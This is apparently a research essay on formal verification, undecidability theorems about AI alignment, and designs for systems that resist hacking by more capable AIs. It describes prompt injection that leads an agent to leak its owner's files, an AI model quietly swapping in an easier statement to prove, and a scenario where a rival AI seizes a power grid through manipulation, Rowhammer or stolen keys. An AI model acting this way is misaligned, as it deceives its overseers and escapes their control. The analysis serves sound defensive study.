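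*The Verification Gap* cites a later version of this paper to support its impossibility claim, but Melo and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion. They propose starting with a finite set of models proved to be aligned and operations proved to preserve alignment. Any model built from these in finitely many steps is then also aligned, and a computer can list all such models one by one. The list is infinite but doesn't include every aligned model.

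They also give a way to turn an existing model into an aligned one:

1. Run the model and wait for its output.
2. Show the input and the output to the judge.
3. If the judge approves, return the output. Otherwise return a substitute that the judge does approve.

The condition on the judge guarantees that an approved substitute exists, so the program can find one by trying possible outputs in turn. This may be slow, and a useless substitute makes the model less accurate, but nobody has to understand the original model. The paper's simplest example is a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. The network may produce numbers below 0 or above 1, so an added final step forces every number into that range.

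The proof establishes alignment only if the judge correctly identifies it. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge would be the main difficulty in practice, and they point out that the same method can produce a provably misaligned model. An AI with bad aims could use the method to ensure that its subordinates obey.

### Must the system always halt?

The filter needs an output to check, so Melo and colleagues require the model to always halt. An ordinary neural network without loops does a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops. A language model generates text one piece at a time until it produces an end marker, which might never come, so its operators set a maximum length. If someone runs the model in a loop to make an agent, the whole system may again run forever.

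The authors therefore want a limit on the entire system, such as a counter that forces it into one of about 32 final states that human specialists have analysed. They suggest 2<sup>80</sup> as a tractable number of steps, which would take 38 million years at a billion steps per second.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) published a later version under the title *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. The title's claim is true if there are only finitely many possible inputs, since one could in principle test them all, but it is false in general. For example, a language can guarantee that every program halts and still have no procedure that decides, for every program, whether it always outputs 0. Melo and colleagues also stress that halting does not make a model aligned or easy to check.

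A system can also be provably safe without ever halting. Suppose an AI controls a power grid, and a judge must approve each command before it takes effect. If the AI hasn't proposed an acceptable command within one second, the system uses a safe default the judge has already approved. "The judge has approved every command so far" is an invariant, so it stays true for as long as the grid operates. Only the individual decisions need a time limit, and forcing a power grid's controller to stop could itself be dangerous.

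However, the judge must account for earlier commands, because a sequence of commands can cause a blackout even if each would be harmless by itself. Melo and colleagues raise this problem when they warn that a judge of single outputs guarantees little about an agent. The builder can give the judge a record of earlier commands, or specify which states of the grid are safe and have the judge reject any command that could lead outside them.

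### A question that a trusted AI can't answer

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, allow the AI to answer "don't know", so the objection that a checker may decline to answer doesn't refute them. They define three properties:

- A system is safe if every answer it gives is correct.
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an artificial general intelligence if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

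They prove that no system has all three. The revised version for the FORC 2026 conference, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "artificial general intelligence" with "human-level reasoning". The new terms are better, because a system that never makes a false claim could still do a great deal of damage, and one that sometimes errs could be harmless.

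Their main example is program verification. An AI called A reads a program and has to say whether it stops on every input. In the simplest case, A itself always stops and always gives the same answer to the same question. Now consider this program:

```
if A(the text of this program) = "always stops": loop forever
otherwise: stop
```

If A answered "always stops", the program would loop forever and A would be wrong. So an accurate A never gives this answer, and the program stops. Anyone who trusts A can therefore conclude that the program stops, but A can't give that answer without making it false.

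A real AI might answer differently each time or never finish, so Panigrahy and Sharan also give a version that works for such systems. Their program receives another program P and a record of one run of A. If the record shows A declaring that P always stops, their program runs P on the same pair of inputs and puts "Not" in front of the result. Otherwise it stops at once. If A is accurate, P stops, so their program always stops too. But if some run of A declared that their program always stops, then the program, given its own text and the record of that run, would have to output its own output with "Not" in front of it, which is impossible. So A has no chance of giving the right answer about this program.

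The paper extends the result to planning, to finding routes through a network, and to checking whether a program ever enters a harmful state. With a deadline of T steps, there is a program that provably keeps running past the deadline, but A can't output that answer unless it runs for almost T steps itself. The paper also covers systems that output probabilities and may be off by up to 0.25. For any such system that always finishes, there is a program that stops with a probability of at least 99%, but for which the system has to output "don't know".

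All of this is correct, but the human's advantage is smaller than it sounds. The human's proof assumes that A is accurate. A can also prove that the program stops if A is accurate, but it can't prove this unconditionally, for much the same reason that Löb's theorem prevents a consistent proof system from proving its own soundness. The human's extra assumption that A is accurate may come from testing A rather than from a proof, and Panigrahy and Sharan accept either source.

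The roles of human and machine can also be reversed. We could write a program that asks a mathematician, Alice, whether it always stops, and loops forever if she says yes. If Alice is never wrong, she can't give the correct answer, but a machine that assumes she is never wrong can. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is superior to AI in general. They distinguish their result from the older argument by J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose that Gödel's theorem makes human minds more powerful than any machine.

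The theorem means that an accurate verifier will return "don't know" for some safe programs, including one built around the verifier itself. If an attacker submits that program, the defender rejects it and loses nothing. According to the paper, retraining the AI verifier to recognise the program doesn't remove the limit, because somebody can then write another program around the new version. Someone building a web server has no reason to include any of these programs.

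Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that programs that call the AI may become common as AI becomes more general. This seems likely, but such calls cause no difficulty by themselves. If a mail program calls the AI to check whether a message is spam and then files it in one of two folders, we can prove that the message ends up in one of them without knowing the AI's answer.

### Systems that keep changing

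Proofs about a fixed program may seem irrelevant to an AI that rewrites itself. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can certify that such an AI will stay safe.

The paper describes self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. What the successor computes may depend only on what the current program computes, and the rule must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. The paper also assumes that the program which never outputs anything is unsafe and has an unsafe successor. The theorem is that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which applies because the answer depends only on the function the program computes and isn't the same for all programs.

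Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. A small example shows that this doesn't follow. Suppose a server must answer every request with a whole number but never with 100, and each update adds 2 to all its answers. A version that always answers 98 is safe, but its successor always answers 100, so the theorem applies. If the server instead starts with a version that always answers 1, later versions answer 3, 5, 7 and so on. These answers are all odd, so none of them is 100. This proves that the server stays safe, even though it never stops changing what it computes.

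The theorem is about every program to which the rule could apply, but the conclusion is about the versions of one system. The original three-step argument makes the same mistake. Gumbau Mezquita does acknowledge that the theorem doesn't make self-modifying systems unsafe, and that it no longer applies if the builder restricts the possible modifications.

The server that installs only proven updates uses such a restriction. It installs a new version if the checker accepts the proof, and otherwise keeps the old one. If the checker is sound, this rule never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, so it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The defender doesn't have to predict which updates somebody will propose.

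Gumbau Mezquita objects that proof-carrying code solves only a problem of timing. A system that starts using a new version before the check has finished runs unverified code in the meantime. Gumbau Mezquita avoids this by having the system halt and wait after each modification. But a server can keep running the old version, which has its own proof, until the check is finished. A useful improvement then arrives later, or never if nobody can find a proof.

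The paper also argues that having one AI supervise another doesn't help. A supervisor has to be as general as the system it checks, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. This may be true of a supervisor that has to work out for itself what an AI will do, but not of a proof checker like Necula and Lee's, which would have been just as reliable if a superintelligence had written the proofs. A proof checker also doesn't need to modify itself, unlike the supervisors in Gumbau Mezquita's theorem.

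The paper also argues against Melo and colleagues. It concedes that somebody could check a single finite machine exhaustively, but uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem to show that no procedure can decide, for every specification, whether it holds on finite machines of all sizes. As with Rice's theorem, we may still be able to prove particular specifications. For example, the proof about copying packets into a 64-byte buffer works for a buffer of any size if we replace 64 with a variable.

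Gumbau Mezquita derives a "trilemma" from this and a result about worst-case computing time: no verifier can be sound, accept everything that is safe, and be fast all at once. A defender can keep soundness and speed by using a verifier that rejects some of what is safe.

### Verifiers that must approve whatever passes the tests

The last of Gumbau Mezquita's theorems appears to rule out every practical verifier, and it depends on a condition called faithfulness. In this part of the paper, a verifier judges each version of a system only by its behaviour on a finite set of inputs. It is faithful if it approves every version that behaves correctly on those inputs.

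The theorem states that an attacker can fool any faithful verifier forever. For each new version of the program, the attacker finds out which inputs the verifier will check, then writes code that behaves correctly on those inputs and incorrectly on all others, so the verifier approves an unsafe program every time.

This is a correct theorem about testing. The original notice program passed all five of its tests, so a faithful verifier that used the same inputs would have to approve it despite the password leak.

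A defender who rejects unproved updates doesn't meet the condition, because a faithful verifier would have to approve an update that passes every test, even without a valid proof. The defender's checker also reads the program's text and a proof, whereas the theorem describes a verifier that samples the program's behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita argues that any verifier that finishes must look at only part of a system's behaviour, but a program's text is finite even when the number of possible inputs isn't, and a proof can cover all of those inputs.

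Gumbau Mezquita considers unfaithful verifiers but dismisses them, arguing that each one either approves nothing or rejects a system that is "genuinely safe". The second half is wrong as stated, because the rejected system has behaved correctly only on the inputs the verifier checked and may be as dangerous as the notice program. Even when a verifier does reject a safe system, that is no reason to distrust its approvals.

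### Conduct and software

Alfonseca and colleagues ask whether a machine will harm humans, and Melo and colleagues ask whether its outputs agree with human values. Proving an answer to either question would require a precise definition of harm or of human values, and often a model of how people and the rest of the world respond to what the AI does. Nobody has these. Both groups assume that the definitions exist so that they can isolate the problem of computability. That is reasonable in a mathematical paper, but it leaves out what is probably the harder problem.

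A theorem that made it impossible to predict an AI's conduct wouldn't make it any harder to determine whether a packet can make a server write outside its buffer. The specification fits in a sentence, and a model of the processor describes everything the program can do to the machine's memory. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, for example, uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. Even if this is right, an unpredictable model running on a verified kernel still can't read memory the kernel hasn't given it access to.

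An AI can write software that anyone can verify, even if its own aims can't be verified, because a proof checker works the same way whoever wrote the proof. This lets defenders accept code from an AI they don't trust, if they wrote the specification themselves, but it would be just as useful to an AI that had seized power.

Conversely, secure software doesn't guarantee that an AI agent will behave well. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an e-mail that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. The attacker may not need a bug in any conventional program, because the agent uses access that its owner gave it. A proof about the operating system would therefore remain valid even if the agent sent out its owner's files. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that classifiers meant to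 detect such attacks do hardly better than chance when the attacker manipulates the context.

A system's security can depend on an AI's judgement. If an AI decides who may open a file, for example, then whether the system meets the specification "only authorised people can open this file" depends on the AI's decisions. The builder can remove this dependence by putting a small verified program between the AI and the file. The program checks every request against a list of authorised people and refuses anyone who isn't on it, even if the AI would let them in. If the rule is instead "let in anyone who has a good reason", no such list exists, and the file's security depends on how the AI behaves.

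*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* distinguishes general from particular results more carefully than its title suggests. It concedes that the computational limits don't make every restricted system or every alignment property hard to verify, but argues that they do limit the prospect of a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended conditions. This is a fair reading of the theorems, and it leaves room for a proof about a particular server.

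## Sorting the arguments against unhackable AI-defended systems

Several people who work on security or AI expect some software to become unhackable, though most of them mean one small part of a larger system.

### Who thinks such systems are possible

In a tweet on 18 May 2026, reprinted in EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, rejected the claim that AI tools for finding bugs will make secure code impossible. In the essay he was announcing, *A shallow dive into formal verification*, Buterin (2026) expects software to split into a secure core and insecure edges. The core would include at least part of the operating system's kernel and, he hopes, eventually much of the hardware. The edges would run in sandboxes with only the permissions they need. A flaw in the core could compromise everything,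 rather than only what one edge can reach, so builders would keep the core small and prove it correct. Buterin thinks the old saying that bugs are inevitable will turn out to be false for the core, but he expects the edges to stay buggy because a program with minor bugs is often better than no program.

Buterin notes that most people call software secure if it never acts against its user's interests or expectations, and nobody can write all of those down. His partial remedy is to state what the software should do in several ways and prove that they agree. For example, a programmer can prove that a fast program in machine instructions always does the same thing as a slow, readable one. He admits that ten versions of Ethereum's software could be provably equivalent and still share a flaw that lets a thief empty other people's accounts.

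Others make similar claims about software. In *flexHEG*, Davidad credits HACMS, a US military research project of the 2010s, with showing that people can build systems "completely free of exploitable bugs in the software domain", but adds that there are still other ways to break in. The LessWrong post *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk* calls unhackable systems "very possible".

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro want proofs to cover more kinds of systems. Their examples include computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time. The login example is mostly about software, but the others also depend on how physical devices behave.

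Sceptics mostly attack these more ambitious claims. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used a verification tool to make sure that bugs in the onboard software would not cause a failure. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the software. By one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in a Mars mission.

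DNA is harder still, because proving a new virus harmless would require modelling what it does in a human body over several years, and in 2022 simulating one very simple cell for 20 minutes was a leading result. A synthesiser that has to refuse a fixed list of sequences needs no such model, since its software only has to compare text, but it would still make a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

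In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) writes "I quite like it" of formal verification, but thinks many papers about using it for AI safety "substantially over-claim". This is compatible with Buterin's view of the core, which concerns software rather than an AI's conduct.

### Arguments that rest on the confusion

One argument is that undecidability means some bug must always remain. Its strongest form starts from the fact that no procedure finds every flaw in every program. A large system contains thousands of programs, and an attacker needs only one flaw. However long defenders search, they cannot know that they have found the last flaw, and a more intelligent attacker may find another.

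Some of the arguments are about defenders who search for flaws and repair them. Buterin quotes developers of the Firefox browser who believe that the number of defects is limited and that defenders can now find them all. They may be right, but without a proof they could not tell when they had finished. He also quotes the view that hardening a system now means spending more on AI than the attackers do. That may be true of bug-hunting, but a proof about a packet parser costs the same whether attackers later spend a thousand dollars or a billion. *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk* points out that vulnerabilities exist only because "someone has to put them there", and the undecidability theorems do not put any flaws into a program.

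Another argument is that a system must be hackable if its owners can reprogram it. It came up in a 2022 discussion of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a post in which Critch imagined an "AI immune system". The whole internet would become much more secure, and a network of devices would use electromagnetic pulses to disable any computer that seemed to be running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked what "way more secure" meant, and whether superhuman AIs had rewritten the systems to be "formally unhackable", even allowing for hardware flaws such as Rowhammer. He did not claim that such systems were impossible, and most of his comment was about the world government that he thought the plan would need.

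A commenter replied that some systems were already effectively unhackable without superhuman help. Such systems run fixed code on special-purpose hardware, never execute anything from outside, and accept very few kinds of input. Another commenter doubted that this could work for computers that look for rogue AIs, because owners would have to keep installing new detection software on them without knowing in advance what kind of program it would be. That requirement, the commenter wrote, "seems to imply being Turing-completely programmable, which seems to imply being hackable".

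If the owners cannot say in advance what a future detector will do, they cannot write a specification for it or prove that the new version is correct. They can still specify what any detector may touch. Suppose the kernel only lets the detector read copies of network traffic and fill in a form with three fields: an address, a location and a reason code. Then the worst that version 3.4 can do to the rest of the system, even if the attacker wrote it, is fill in the form wrongly or leave it blank. The website that runs visitors' programs relied on the same kind of isolation.

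The first commenter proposed a design much like this. Many computers would inspect the traffic, each with a small separate device that could send only fixed-format alerts. These alerts would be a supervising computer's only connection to the outside. Each inspecting computer would also send a regular signal, perhaps 100 times a second, so a crash would be noticed at once, and a person would review the evidence before anyone fired a pulse. The second commenter then conceded that a complex, programmable system "might or might not be hackable", depending on its code and inputs.

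That design doesn't make the detector good at its job, however, and the rest of the discussion turned to this problem.

### Arguments that survive in a narrower form

Undecidability does limit a defender who has to recognise hostile code, as Cohen proved for viruses, and rogue AIs are probably harder to define than viruses. The second commenter listed four possibilities for the detector:

1. It is imprecise and acts on slight suspicion, so it shuts down a great many innocent computers.
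2. It is imprecise and acts only on strong suspicion, so a rogue AI can probably avoid it.
3. It is precise and never needs updating, which means its builders solved a very hard problem in advance, without testing it on later AIs.
4. It is precise because its builders keep updating it, so attackers can target the builders.

Isolation only partly helps with the fourth case. A malicious update to the detector cannot take over the supervising computer, but it can make the detector ignore one particular AI. Even a low error rate causes trouble on a large scale. Detectors that examine a billion programs a day and wrongly flag one in a million will raise 1,000 false alarms a day, each of which could destroy somebody's computer.

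The argument is therefore strong against anyone who has to judge what other people run on their own machines. The institution in *AGI and Lock-in* would be in this position if it tried to stop everyone on Earth from writing computer viruses. But it could protect its own servers without judging arbitrary programs, by refusing code that lacks a proof or running that code in isolation. So its servers might keep out an attack even if the institution had failed to notice a rival preparing it.

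Some inherited code may also be hard to prove correct. AI has proved properties of libraries that were written without proofs, but those libraries had clear tasks. Suppose a company has patched its payroll program for forty years. Nobody remembers the reason for half of its rules, but employees would complain if any of them changed. The only accurate specification may be as long as the program itself, and proving that the program matches it would be of little use.

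The owner can still isolate the payroll program from the rest of the system. It might pay somebody the wrong salary, but it could not read the encryption keys or change the kernel. This works only if the administrator sets the program's permissions correctly. The argument still fully applies to old code that the owner can neither replace nor isolate, such as a processor's built-in software.

Cost is a more practical objection. Attackers can choose the easiest way in, while the defender has to pay for a proof of everything in the core, and pay again when the core changes. AI has already made proofs much cheaper, and an AI that controls a large share of the world's computers could produce proofs that no company would pay for today. Cost therefore limits how large a proven core can be at any given time, but it doesn't rule one out.

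Somebody also has to read the statement the AI proved. Buterin recalls that an AI model once replaced the statement he had asked it to prove with an easier one. The checker could not have caught this, since the easier statement was true. A fixed specification, like the one in DeepMind's Signal project, prevents this substitution, but people still have to understand the specification.

### Arguments that never depended on undecidability

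Many good objections to unhackable systems would be just as strong if a program could solve the halting problem. Five of them need little explanation:

- **Incomplete specifications:** the owner may forget to forbid something, and the program may then do it without violating its specification.
- **Deceptive sensor data:** a verified controller that opens a dam when the water gauge reads too high will also open it if somebody has tampered with the gauge.
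- **Physical attacks:** someone who can reach a computer may replace a chip, or work out a secret key by measuring how much electricity the computer uses.
- **Learned components:** a neural network that recognises faces may admit a stranger even though all the code around it is correct.
- **People with access:** an administrator can give away a password because of a bribe, a threat or a convincing lie.

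A sixth objection concerns cryptography, and it is different because even a complete specification, honest staff and perfect hardware would not answer it.

### When a hard problem turns out to be easier

Most proofs about secure communication are reductions, which show that anyone who could break the system could also solve a certain mathematical problem. For example, Buterin describes a theorem in Lean about the handshake in the Signal app. According to the theorem, someone who only listens to the handshake can't tell the resulting key from a random one unless they can also solve the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem, which is about large numbers.

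People believe the problems behind ciphers are hard because many experts have looked for quick ways to solve them and failed, but no one has proved it. Proving it would also require proving that P is not equal to NP, which roughly means that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. That result would not be enough by itself, since the particular problem behind a cipher might still be easy.

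One example is HAWK, a method for making digital signatures. The owner of a secret key signs a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If a server accepts only signed commands, its security depends on nobody but the key's owner being able to sign them. HAWK's designers meant it to be safe even from quantum computers, and had entered it in a US government competition to choose new standards. It had survived two years of expert review.

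HAWK's security rests on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The attacker has to work out how to turn one grid to fit exactly onto another, which is easy to picture in two dimensions but seems extremely hard in hundreds. Earlier researchers had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the grid, but they had not established whether anyone could find one in HAWK's grid.

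Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found one such weakness. Several copies of the model worked together for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. Their supervisor, who knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, mainly helped to organise the work. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, another showed how to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

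For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected amount of computation needed to find the secret key fell by a factor of 67 million, from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they need keys twice as long to be as secure as people had thought. According to The Hacker News (2026), HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew from the competition on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published it.

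Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack harmed no one. But suppose a company had already installed HAWK on a server, with a proof that the machine code implements it exactly. The proof would still have been correct, but the server would have accepted forged orders, because its specification requires it to accept any order whose signature passes the check. Patching the code would not have helped, since the code had no bug.

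A rival's greater intelligence could matter most in attacking a proof's assumptions. The rival can't produce an input that breaks a correct proof, but it can discover a faster way to solve a problem that the proof assumes is hard. The defender may not find out until the rival uses that method to send forged orders.

Anthropic's other results suggest that some assumptions are much safer than others. The model also improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The attack works on seven of the cipher's ten scrambling rounds and requires the encryptions of about 2<sup>105</sup> messages chosen by the attacker, so ordinary AES remains secure. LEA, a less studied cipher for small devices, fared worse. The best earlier attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2<sup>86</sup> steps, and the new one takes less than an hour on a desktop computer, though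 the full 24-round cipher remains unbroken.

A true theorem can even help an attacker if it leaves out something the attacker can do. Buterin describes an encryption method that Michael Rabin published in 1979. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two secret primes. Rabin proved that anyone who can decrypt messages can also find those primes. Ronald Rivest soon noticed that an attacker might trick the owner of the primes into decrypting a message. Suppose n is 77. The attacker squares 10, gets the remainder 23, and asks the owner to decrypt it. Several numbers have squares that leave the remainder 23, so the owner may reply with 45 instead of 10. The difference between 45 and 10 is 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77, so the attacker now knows both primes.

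A defender can reduce the danger from new mathematics by choosing longer keys than seem necessary, or by requiring two signatures that depend on unrelated problems. For short orders between computers that already share secret numbers, the defender needs no unproved assumption at all:

1. Both computers have the same list of random keys. Each key is a pair of numbers, a and b, below a prime p with 128 binary digits.
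2. To send the order m, the first computer also sends the code t = a × m + b, keeping only the remainder after division by p.
3. The second computer does the same calculation and obeys only if the codes match. Then both computers delete the key.

An attacker who has seen m and t can't work out a, because for every possible a there is exactly one b that gives the same code. The right code for a different order depends on a, so every value is equally likely. Even with unlimited computing power, the attacker's guess has a one in p chance of being right, or about one in 10<sup>38</sup>. Longer codes would make the chance smaller.

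Somebody first has to deliver the keys secretly, so this doesn't work between a website and its first-time visitors. But an organisation that controls both ends can send the keys on a disk.

### A proven core against a later rival

Suppose an AI called A controls a country's electricity grid through computers at 500 substations. Ten years later a more capable AI, called B, tries to take the grid away. Each computer has a verified kernel that separates three programs:

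- **The controller** operates the switches. It has a proof that it changes them only when an order carries a valid code and would leave the substation in a safe state.
- **The messenger** sends and receives network traffic. It has no proof.
- **The viewer** uses a neural network to look for intruders in camera pictures. It has no proof either, and can report only a number from 0 to 9 to A.

The core consists of the kernel, the controller, and the checker that decides which updates to install in the other two. The messenger and the viewer are edges, and A should expect B to take over both.

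The proofs rule out the attacks that hackers normally use. B can't send the controller a malformed order that overflows its memory. B can practise on any number of its own copies of the software, but there is no flaw of that kind to find. If B takes over the messenger, it can read, delay or delete orders, but it can't invent one that the controller will accept. It can't replay an old order either, because the controller has deleted the key. If B takes over the viewer, it can report any number from 0 to 9 but can't reach the switches. A hostile update to the controller fails unless it comes with a valid proof, and then it does only what A's specification allows.

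B can still make the edges do anything they are allowed to do. It could make every viewer report 0 while people cut through the fences. It could also use the messengers to cut off all 500 substations at once, since the proof covers which orders a controller accepts and does not guarantee that any arrive. The controllers would then follow their fallback rules and keep the electricity flowing, so A would lose control of the switches without B gaining it. If B only wants to end A's rule, that might achieve much of its goal.

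New mathematics is another possible route, depending on how A authorises its orders. If every controller checks the same kind of digital signature, one discovery like the attack on HAWK would open all 500 substations at once. A can prevent this by using the one-time codes. Each key is 32 bytes, so a substation receiving one order every second uses about a gigabyte of keys a year, and a one-terabyte disk would last roughly a thousand years. B would then have to copy a disk, either on its way to the substation or wherever A keeps its own copy.

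The hardware remains a weak point, particularly because the viewer and the controller share a computer. Once B controls the viewer, it can run its own code there and try to flip bits in the controller's memory with Rowhammer. The messenger raises a related problem because a network card can often write to memory directly, without going through the kernel. The processor therefore needs a separate unit to confine the card, and the proof has to assume that this unit works.

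A could include such faults in its proofs. In *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer*, Berger and Naseredini mathematically describe programs running on memory where accessing one location can change another. But such a description covers only known faults. In *Rowhammer*, Cojocar and Leong (2026) write from experience at Intel that "Security assumptions have a finite lifespan", because researchers have got around protections that once seemed effective.

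Separate hardware is a simpler answer. A could give the controller its own computer, which never runs the viewer's code, or use three computers that compare their results before any switch moves. To defeat the three, B would probably have to cause the same fault in at least two of them at once, or tamper with the chips before A installs them.

B could also attack A instead of the substations. None of these proofs covers A's judgement. If B convinces A that a certain order is wise, perhaps by feeding it false reports for months, A will send the order with a valid code. B could also get an order sent with a valid code by changing A's aims or stealing the keys from the place where A runs. All 500 controllers will carry out such an order as long as it leaves each substation in a safe state.
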